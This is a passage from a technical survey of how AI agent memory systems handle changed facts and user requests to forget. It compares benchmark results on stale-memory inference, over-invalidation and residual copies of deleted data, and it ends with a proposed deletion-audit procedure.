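| CUPMEM | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ordinary models. For Type I changes, it recognised 92% when asked directly but resisted only 30% of the questions that presupposed the old state. A benchmark with only direct questions would have made it look nearly reliable. It did worse on Type II changes on all three probes.

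The presupposing questions come after the injury, so an agent might take the mention of a daily ride as news that the leg has healed. One could argue that this makes the questions unfair, but the judge's instructions accept any answer that acknowledges the new state. An agent could therefore suggest a route and ask about the leg, but almost none of the systems did even that.

Another concern is that the leading ordinary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also wrote the probe questions, and the judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is from the same family. STALE compared the judge with people on 240 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and the two agreed on 95.8%. The judge was slightly too strict. It accepted 2 of the 133 answers that people rejected, and rejected 8 of the 107 that people accepted. Seven of those eight were answers to requests for help, where agreement was 91.25%.

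Agreement was similar for the two models, at 96.7% for Gemini and 95.0% for GPT-5.4, so favouritism by the judge is unlikely to explain much of the 40-point gap between them. But the check cannot rule out that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions that suited it.

### Retrieved but not used

LightMem had the highest score of the existing memory systems, and STALE's designers examined where it failed. They checked whether the old and new statements were among the 20 memories that it retrieved for each question:

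| | Direct | Presupposing | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statement retrieved | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Old statement ranked first | 88.2% | 84.5% | 25.5% |
| New statement ranked first | 5.2% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| Answers that failed when the new statement was retrieved | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

For direct questions, LightMem retrieved the new statement 77.5% of the time, yet 56.1% of the answers in those cases failed. For requests for help, it retrieved the old statement first much less often, but most of those answers failed too.

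LightMem also had a fault in storage. When the new statement arrived, the system looked up the three most similar memories to check whether any needed an update. The old statement was among them in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem updated it in only 3.3% of those. Without an update, both statements stayed in the store, with nothing to indicate that one undermined the other.

In one case, a user who had lived in Seattle was setting up utilities in Austin. The agent said the user had moved to Austin when asked directly, but it gave Seattle advice when a request for neighbourhood resources assumed the user still lived there. For that request, the Seattle memory ranked first and the best Austin memory ranked tenth.

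Much of LightMem's failure probably comes from its answering model, GPT-4o-mini, which did not make the inference. That model scored only 8.7% by itself, even though its prompt always included both statements. Dates would help less here than they did with the contradictory facts in StaleBench, because a model can know that the injury came after the cycling remark and still not connect the two.

### Making the inference when the news arrives

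CUPMEM, a prototype by STALE's designers, tries to settle such conflicts before anyone asks a question. It stores facts under a fixed scheme of ten areas of life, such as health and mobility or routine and transport. When a new session arrives, it works as follows:

1. A language model extracts statements about the user's current situation and files each one in the scheme.
2. The system looks for old memories that the news could affect. It searches the same area, other areas that the change might plausibly reach, and a limited selection from the rest of the store.
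3. A language model decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown.

The last option suits the cyclist because a broken leg rules out the bike but does not show how they now get to work. When a question arrives, the system checks the question's premises against these decisions and prevents the answering model from relying on a stale memory.

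CUPMEM scored 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini, nearly eight times that model's score without it and well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. Its advantage over Gemini was largest on presupposing questions. On requests for help, it scored lower than Gemini, with 32% against 71% for Type I and 43% against 55% for Type II.

One likely reason is that a request for help requires more than blocking an old memory. A good commute plan must avoid cycling and also account for the injury, and the judge is instructed to fail answers that are too generic. An agent that offered a standard list of buses, trains and taxis might therefore fail even though it correctly left out cycling.

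The small answering model probably contributed as well. Xiong and colleagues adapted CUPMEM to their setting, in which an agent returns to a team, and ran it with Qwen3.5-122B on a small subset of Type II cases. CUPMEM passed 75% of the requests for help and 80.6% of all probes. However, it used about two million tokens per case, roughly four times as many as their own method, TRACE, which passed 58.9%.

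The choice of model also made a large difference in their main experiment. With MemTX as the memory method, overall accuracy on Type II was 62.3% for Gemini 3 Flash but only 26.9% for DeepSeek-v4-flash. TRACE raised these scores to 88.8% and 54.4%, slightly larger gains than it achieved with Qwen. The scores can't be properly compared with the original results because the setting was adapted, but they suggest that better memory management helps strong models as well as weak ones.

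CUPMEM's 68.0% may not carry over to other implementations. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the system, ran it with DeepSeek-v4-flash and reported 51.7% on STALE, though they used their own accuracy measure. The fixed scheme also limits CUPMEM, because the store has no natural place for a change in a part of life that the scheme does not cover. STALE's designers say they built the scheme without using the benchmark's cases, but they designed both the scheme and the benchmark. Still, CUPMEM finds the affected memories itself, whereas *PACMI* received its dependency links from annotators.

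### When the user has stated the rule

STALE leaves the agent to infer the connection between two facts. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tests an apparently easier situation, in which the user states the connection but never the result. A user might say early on that they will switch to a medication called Thrynexol if they develop high blood pressure. Later they mention having high blood pressure, and the agent has to work out that they now take Thrynexol.

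This task is called Cascade. In the companion task, Absence, a fact changes, but no rule supplies a new value for another fact that depended on it. For example, if the user has moved to a new city, the old commute time is no longer reliable and nobody has stated the new one. The correct answer is that the commute time is uncertain.

*MEME* has 100 short histories of about 35,000 tokens each, with invented names so that a model cannot answer from its training. For both tasks, an agent gets credit only if it answers correctly before and after the change. This stops an agent with an empty memory from earning points on absence criteria by always saying "I'm not sure", because that answer is wrong before the change.

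The results were very poor:

| Configuration | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six memory systems | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the whole history | 3% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history | 5% | 34% |
| Notes in one file, maintained by Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with only the relevant facts | 60% | 80% |

The memory systems used GPT-4.1-mini throughout, which did no better with the whole history in its prompt, so their stores were not the only problem. Retrieving more memories did not help with Cascade. When the searches returned 20 or 40 items, both the rule and the change were in the prompt for 45% of the Cascade failures and 84% of the Absence failures.

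Prompts that spelled out the reasoning helped when the relevant facts had reached the answering model. Jung and colleagues told the model to identify the rule, check whether its source had changed and then state the value. With an ordinary embedding search, the Cascade score rose to 34% and the Absence score to 42% on a subset of 20 histories. But the prompt gives the model the reasoning that the test is supposed to measure, and using it for every question made the system worse at simple recall.

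The best memory agent kept all its notes in one text file, which Claude Opus 4.7 maintained. When Opus recorded a fact, it also noted what the fact depended on. When a change arrived, Opus looked for these notes and wrote the new value into the file, so the answering model only had to read it. Opus did not help Mem0 or Graphiti much, because those systems break conversations into separate facts and lose the wording of the condition a fact depends on.

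This agent cost about 23 times as much as the same design with GPT-4.1-mini. Its score for reporting how a value had changed over time also fell from 70% to 20% on the same 20 histories.

An answer key is easy to get wrong even with stated rules. Jung and colleagues later removed ten Absence questions because the conversation contained the replacement value, so "uncertain" was the wrong answer.

### Assumptions that an answer never states

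An agent can know about a change and still plan around the old situation. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, argue that ordinary fact-checking often misses this because the draft answer never states the outdated assumption. For example, after a user moves from Seattle to Austin, an agent may draft a list of weekend ideas that suits someone in Seattle without stating "you live in Seattle". A checker that extracts claims from the draft then has nothing to compare with the user's move.

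When asked to list the assumptions in draft answers to STALE's questions, GPT-5.5 found the outdated one in 88% of answers to direct questions and in all answers to questions that presupposed it, but in only 38% of answers to requests for help. Showing it examples or telling it to reason step by step reduced that last rate to 13%. The rates are consistent with a sample of only 16 drafts per question type, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap between requests for help and the other two types is large.

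The StateAuditor system adds a check that starts from the memory. It lists the facts about the user that have changed and tests the draft answer against the current value of each. In the final version, a model must also quote the old and new statements. Before the system uses a change to rewrite the answer, ordinary code confirms that each quotation matches a real entry and that the new statement is later than the old one.

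Sun and He tested it on all 400 STALE scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the drafts from retrieved excerpts, and GPT-5.5 was the judge. The table averages the two types of change:

| Version | Direct | Presupposing | Help | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 45.3% | 17.0% | 56.3% | 39.5% |
| Earlier StateAuditor | 73.5% | 66.0% | 66.3% | 68.6% |
| StateAuditor with quoted changes | 71.5% | 71.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |

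Most of the improvement comes from auditing the draft. The quoted changes add five points, mainly on requests for help. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the quoted changes, scored 69.2%, so the extra computation does not explain the gain. Scoring with STALE's original Gemini judge also showed an improvement of about six points.

The code can check quotations and dates, but not whether one statement invalidates the other. When Sun and He gave it 290 genuine, correctly ordered pairs in which the later statement did not replace the earlier one, it accepted all of them. On a harder set of 120 scenarios that Claude wrote, the system did not significantly change accuracy.

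The full system also rewrote 80% of the drafts on questions without a conflict, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. Three judge models rated between 56% and 94% of these additions unnecessary. A version that repaired answers only after finding an outdated fact rewrote 3% of these drafts and scored 72.3% on STALE. For an everyday assistant, having fewer unnecessary additions seems well worth the small loss in accuracy.

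### Invalidating too much

Every STALE scenario contains a change that matters, so an agent that distrusted all its old memories could avoid many of the mistakes the benchmark tests for. With real users, that agent would keep asking whether they still live in the same place.

Wang and colleagues measure this error directly. Suppose an agent has stored that a user is free on Friday afternoon and has therefore planned a review for 3 p.m. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. The agent should drop the planned review but keep a stored preference for short meetings, even though both memories concern meetings.

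The StateGraph system links facts that may depend on one another. For each link, it asks a language model whether the second fact would still hold if the first no longer did and all other evidence stayed the same. It invalidates the second fact only if that fact would no longer hold and nothing else supports it. If the answer is unclear, it marks the second fact as uncertain.

On the researchers' 50 cases, StateGraph invalidated 5.2% of the facts it should have kept and missed 10.8% of those it should have invalidated. The rebuilt CUPMEM invalidated 10.6% and missed 29.6%. When the researchers changed StateGraph to mark every linked fact as stale, its rate of wrongful invalidation rose to 25.0%. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and did not record how many times they ran each system, so the comparison with CUPMEM needs an independent test.

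A later statement that seems to contradict an earlier one doesn't always replace it. *MemConflict* tests this with 12 simulated users, whose histories average about 204,000 tokens. Its updates are explicit, but it mixes them with two kinds of conflict in which the newest statement should not automatically replace the older one. In one, a fixed fact about the user, such as their birthplace, is stated correctly at first and incorrectly later. In the other, both statements are true under different conditions, as when someone prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

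| System | True update | False contradiction | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 49.7% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Memobase | 40.6% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Letta | 39.6% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| MemOS | 37.9% | 43.8% | 84.5% |
| A-Mem | 36.0% | 26.4% | 71.2% |
| Mem0 | 12.2% | 19.4% | 76.7% |

LangMem was the best at following true updates and the worst at keeping preferences that depend on conditions, possibly because it treats a user's evening preference as a replacement for the morning one. Mem0 shows nearly the opposite pattern. A developer who chose a system by its update score alone would pick the one most likely to forget conditional preferences, such as coffee in the morning.

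The false contradictions are harder to interpret. A birthplace cannot change, so one of the two statements must be wrong, and MemConflict always treats the later one as wrong. A real user who names a different birthplace may be correcting an earlier slip, or the agent may have misunderstood the first time. Asking the user would often be the best response, but the benchmark gives credit only for the original value.

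## Does silence about a deleted memory show that it is gone?

Sometimes a user explicitly asks the agent to forget something. The agent may then stop mentioning the information while copies remain in storage, so an answer that leaves it out is weak evidence that it was deleted.

### A finished task and a leaked secret

When the academic finishes the library visit, Memora's trace records a deletion, but the academic only wants an accurate to-do list. The agent can keep the visit as history in case the academic later asks what they did that week.

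Someone who asks an agent to erase a door code or a diagnosis they shared by mistake wants no copy to survive in any form. After such a request, even a correct answer about the past would be a failure. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, recognises a right to erasure.

An absence criterion cannot confirm that a memory was erased, because an agent meets it whenever its answer to a single question leaves the memory out. The memory may still be in the raw message log, a summary, an embedding or a cache (a temporary copy that speeds up later requests), and it may surface when the user asks something else.

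*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how several memory systems, and a language model with the whole conversation in its prompt, handled users' requests to forget. Although nothing was ever deleted from that prompt, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash this setup had the highest forgetting score, 53.6%, because the model often obeyed the instruction to keep quiet. It scored only 32.9% on indirect and adversarial questions.

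### Copies the user never wrote

Much of an agent's memory is text that a language model wrote from what the user said. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant a new door code. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate fact about the code. A week later it uses the summary to write a profile entry. If Alice asks it to forget her message and the software deletes only that message, the code remains in the summary, the separate fact and the profile entry.

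Copies of a deleted memory can also remain in storage. A database may mark a deleted row's space as free without overwriting it, and some search indexes only hide a deleted embedding, which can be enough to reconstruct much of the original text. Backups made before the deletion still contain the memory, and version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets in LoCoMo conversations and had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, write the memories. They then deleted the original messages and looked for the secrets in all the files. The table counts how many they could still recover:

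| Deletion method | Exact text in readable memories | Exact text in raw files | Identified from embeddings | Topic in a derived memory | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 14 | 35 | 26 | 22 | 35 |
| Destroying the message's own encryption key | 14 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 22 |
| Linera, which links keys to their sources | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test assumes that someone has obtained every file and the current keys, as a thief or a server's operator might. An ordinary user can't read a database's free space. But the 14 exact copies in readable memories are a problem for ordinary users too, because the agent can retrieve them for its next answer.

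A more capable memory-writing model can make this worse by recording details more faithfully. Qwen2.5-7B copied 60 of 71 secrets into its own memories. After ordinary deletion, 70 of the 71 were recoverable, and destroying each message's key still left 67 recoverable.

### The Forgetting Residue Score

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, propose a score that measures leakage separately for each layer of storage. They plant random codes in LongMemEval conversations, delete them, and question the agent again. For a layer t, the Forgetting Residue Score is:

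FRSₜ = E[AERₜ(M′, c)]

Here c is the deleted code, M′ is the memory after deletion, AERₜ is the rate at which questions recover the code from that layer, and E is the average over the tests. The main reported score is that of the worst layer, so a message log that no longer reveals the code cannot make up for a summary that does.

The next table gives this worst-layer score for five ways of handling a deletion, with Gemma 3 12B as the model. One version of the agent stored the user's original messages, and the other stored summaries of key facts.

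| Deletion mode | Original messages | Key-fact summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Remove the code from the original messages | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Also rewrite the affected summaries | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Remove the code from every layer | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Replace the code with "[REDACTED]" in every layer | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Deleting only the original messages did not change the score of the agent with summaries, which was 0.21 with or without the deletion. The score started below 0.79 because the summaries had usually left the code out. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.22 in the same condition. All three methods that also dealt with the summaries brought the score to zero.

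Each score of zero comes from only 50 test histories, so a true leakage rate of a few per cent could easily go unnoticed. The score also covers only messages and summaries. The second deletion mode leaves the old embeddings in place, yet it scores 0.00 for original messages because the agent cannot read a code out of an embedding.

Random codes also differ from what most people want erased, such as a diagnosis. Exact matching easily detects a leaked code, but it would miss a paraphrased diagnosis. Summaries may also keep a diagnosis more often than a meaningless string, in which case real secrets would leak more often than the codes do.

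### The cost of deleting every copy

To delete derived copies, a system needs a record of which memories came from which messages. Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, treats everything in the model's context when it writes a memory as a source of that memory. It encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of all its sources. Destroying one source's key makes every memory derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups, so the system does not have to find them.

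This also destroys memories that have nothing to do with the secret. If a user deletes a random share p of their messages, a memory written from f messages survives with a probability of about:

(1 − p)ᶠ

If 1% of messages are deleted, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 100 has a 37% chance. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions and consulted earlier summaries, but 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The system can rewrite lost memories from the remaining messages, which restored its answer quality after a 1% deletion.

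*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) takes a similar approach with a system called DeLLM, which records which earlier messages the model saw before each reply. When it deletes a message, it also deletes the replies the model wrote after seeing it. To limit how many replies are lost, it shows the model at most five relevant messages at a time. After deletion, the system correctly answered 2.5% of questions about the deleted personal facts, close to the 1% to 1.7% for a model with no memory, and it still answered every question about the remaining facts.

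Using similarity search to choose what to delete was much less precise. In a smaller comparison, it had to delete so much to match DeLLM that accuracy on the remaining facts fell from 100% to 25.8%. However, the requests identified the exact message to remove, and real users are often vaguer.

Neither system can erase a secret that the user repeated independently in another message, unless the request covers that message too.

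### Thirteen configurations and a misleading zero

Other failures occur because a deletion command removes the wrong memory, or none. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) compared thirteen configurations of memory software on 385 difficult cases in ten categories. Each case saves some facts, issues a command to replace or remove one, and runs a search. The system passes if the top ten results contain the required text and none of the forbidden text. A pass means that the fact is absent from those results, but it may still be on the disk.

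MemPalace, which keeps everything word for word, passed none of the 385 cases. It could not have passed any, because it has no delete function. For other systems, Yang marks cases that need a missing function as not applicable and reports scores with and without them. Yang also describes MemPalace as saturating recall, with 60 of 150 on Memora, a score that needs explaining.

MemPalace passed 28 of 50 remembering questions, 32 of 50 reasoning questions and none of the recommendation questions. Its total of 60 out of 150 is only 40%, and LangGraph's store reached 67, so "saturating" is the wrong word. Yang converted the operations in Memora's weekly traces directly into commands, then used substring matching to compare the retrieved text with the recorded values. No model wrote answers for a judge to assess, so the total is also not a FAMA score. The comparison does show that a store can retrieve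 facts reasonably well without being able to delete any.

Yang's main argument is that the stage at which a language model intervenes affects which deletions succeed. These are the pass rates for four revealing categories:

| System | When a language model intervenes | Same identifier, written differently | Same name, another script | Two similar identifiers | Two facts in one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
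| Lethe | Never | 5% | 0% | 82% | 0% |
| LangGraph | Never | 5% | 3% | 69% | 0% |
| Letta | Never | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A-MEM | When saving | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | When saving | 100% | 100% | 0% | 8% |
| Lethe | When changing or deleting | 92% | 100% | 79% | 78% |
| LangGraph | When changing or deleting | 100% | 100% | 79% | 85% |

A-MEM and Mem0 use a model to process facts as they arrive. They could connect different spellings of a name, but a request to delete alice@x also affected alice.smith@x. A model that runs at deletion time can compare the request with the stored facts and infer what the user meant. It can also replace half of a sentence and keep the rest. Adding a deletion-time model raised Lethe's overall pass rate from 63.4% to 91.7% and LangGraph's from 62.9% to 93.2%.

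The evidence for intervening at deletion is stronger than the evidence about saving. Letta used only embeddings in these tests, with no language model, and its results in all four categories are almost the same as A-MEM's. Loose matching may explain both halves of the pattern, since a search that treats two spellings as one identifier can easily confuse two similar identifiers.

With the model, Lethe's pass rate on similar identifiers fell from 82% to 79%. Some of the failures are scoring errors, because a substring match can find the deleted identifier inside a longer one that should remain in memory.

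Yang built Lethe, so it is reassuring that the gain on LangGraph was similar. DeepSeek-V3 both drafted 253 of the cases and handled the deletions, which could have inflated the gains, but they were larger on the cases that people wrote. On 77 cases from outside contributors, the gains were 11.7 and 18.1 points, which is still useful but well below the main result.

### When the user asks in conversation

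Yang sends commands straight to the memory store, whereas a user types something like "please forget my address" and relies on the agent to act on it. Xie and colleagues test how agents handle such requests with BEMULA, a benchmark of 50 long dialogues and 135 requests. Every dialogue has a control version in which small talk replaces the request. An agent gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it recalls the fact in the control version, so an agent that never saved the fact gets no credit.

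Here are four of the systems, all with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| System | Knew the fact without a request | Forgot it on request | Kept other facts | Resisted adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 75.0% | 53.6% | 46.0% | 32.9% |
| LangMem | 92.0% | 40.6% | 74.0% | 35.7% |
| Mem0 | 87.9% | 17.0% | 86.7% | 12.6% |
| LightMem | 94.6% | 12.9% | 94.0% | 10.4% |

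No system fully honoured more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). This is partly because the scoring is strict, with one wrong answer about an unrelated fact failing the whole request. But the separate scores are also poor, and they reveal different problems.

Many systems have no way to act on a request to forget. A simple retrieval system, for example, saves "forget my address" as one more message. Other systems forget too much. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem kept only 20.0% of the facts it should have kept, and deleted some that no request mentioned, such as a street address. The model with the whole conversation in its prompt also withheld unrelated facts, replying "I don't have that information" in 66 of its 81 failures on them.

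When a fact was replaced, every system using the two stronger models gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but none withheld the old value on more than 30.5% of the adversarial questions. A system could therefore handle updates well and still reveal an old value that the user wanted erased.

In one of Ohrimenko's tests, gpt-5-nano's accuracy on a set of facts rose from 89% to 95% after it was asked to forget them, possibly because each request repeated the fact.

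### Secrets that no message states

Deleting every copy of a statement may not be enough if other memories imply it. Zhang and colleagues wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary messages that reveal each secret only when combined. For example, one message might mention a contract with a company, another a filing that shows who owns the company, and a third a dinner with the owner's spouse.

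They define successful deletion precisely. Let D be the messages that state the secret, and let each set S be a smallest group of other messages that together imply it. A set of deleted messages X removes the secret if:

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

In words, the system has to delete every direct statement and at least one message from each revealing combination. It can keep the rest.

Zhang and colleagues then asked about each secret in two ways. In one, the system ran its own search. In the other, they gave the same model all the surviving evidence directly. The ranges cover four models and a store that searches individual messages:

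| Deleted messages | Recovered through the system's search | Recovered from surviving evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Those that state the secret | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| Those and ten more that a language model chose | 8–11% | 41–46% |

After the larger deletion, the system seemed to have forgotten roughly 90% of the secrets, but over 40% were still recoverable. Deleting at most five well-chosen messages would have broken all the combinations of messages that made recovery possible, so ten deletions could have been enough. The main problem was finding those messages, because a filing about a firm's owner has little in common with a request to forget a relationship.

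The second column sets a demanding standard, since an outsider would rarely know which records to combine. It matters most for someone who can search the whole store, or for a future version of the assistant with better retrieval.

Images can also reveal a deleted fact. In *MemLeak* (2026), deleted facts leaked in 48.7% of cases. Tracking which items came from the deleted fact reduced this to 12.0%, and having a model check the remaining images reduced it to 2.0%. But that check flagged 21% of the images for removal, which could be too many to lose from someone's photo collection.

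### What current assistants delete

The major assistants let users delete different things. Ohrimenko tried ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini and published one example of information persisting in each:

| Assistant | What the user can delete | What happened in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Whole chats and saved memories | The user asked it to forget a fact, which reappeared in the next exchange |
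| Copilot | Whole chats and saved memories | The user removed a saved memory and asked Copilot to forget it, but the fact remained in the chat |
| Gemini | Whole chats and individual prompts | The user deleted prompts, but Gemini's replies still contained clues |

These examples show that a promise to forget and an empty list of saved memories can both be misleading. Because they are single examples within one chat, they do not show how often deletion fails or whether a fact would carry over to a new chat.

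OpenAI also treats chats and saved memories separately. According to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI makes exceptions for chats it has already separated from the user's identity and chats it must keep for security or legal reasons. It may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

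If a user turns off ChatGPT's "Reference chat history" setting, OpenAI schedules the information ChatGPT remembered from past chats to be deleted within 30 days, but the chats themselves stay. Someone who wants a door code erased should therefore delete both the saved memory and every chat that mentions the code.

### A sound deletion test

An evaluator could combine the best parts of these experiments. For a door code, the test might work like this:

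1. **Establish what the agent knew.** Ask for the code before deletion, or in a copy of the history without the request. Also ask an agent that never received it. In one of Ohrimenko's tests, models with no memory still answered about a third of the questions correctly.
2. **Delete the code and ask again in a new session.** Use several wordings, including indirect questions such as what a visitor needs to know.
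3. **Inspect every layer.** Search the message log, summaries, embeddings, caches and backups, and report each result separately. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, make a similar point about models that keep facts in a database: overall accuracy after deletion cannot reveal where a surviving fact comes from.
4. **Check the neighbouring memories.** The agent should still know the user's address and the building manager's name, unless the request covered them.
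5. **Give the agent a new code.** It should be able to learn this one, which rules out an agent that now refuses to discuss door codes at all.

If the provider allows itself 30 days to finish a deletion, the evaluator should inspect the layers again after that period. Outside researchers can carry out the other steps on a commercial assistant, but usually only the provider can inspect its logs, caches and backups.
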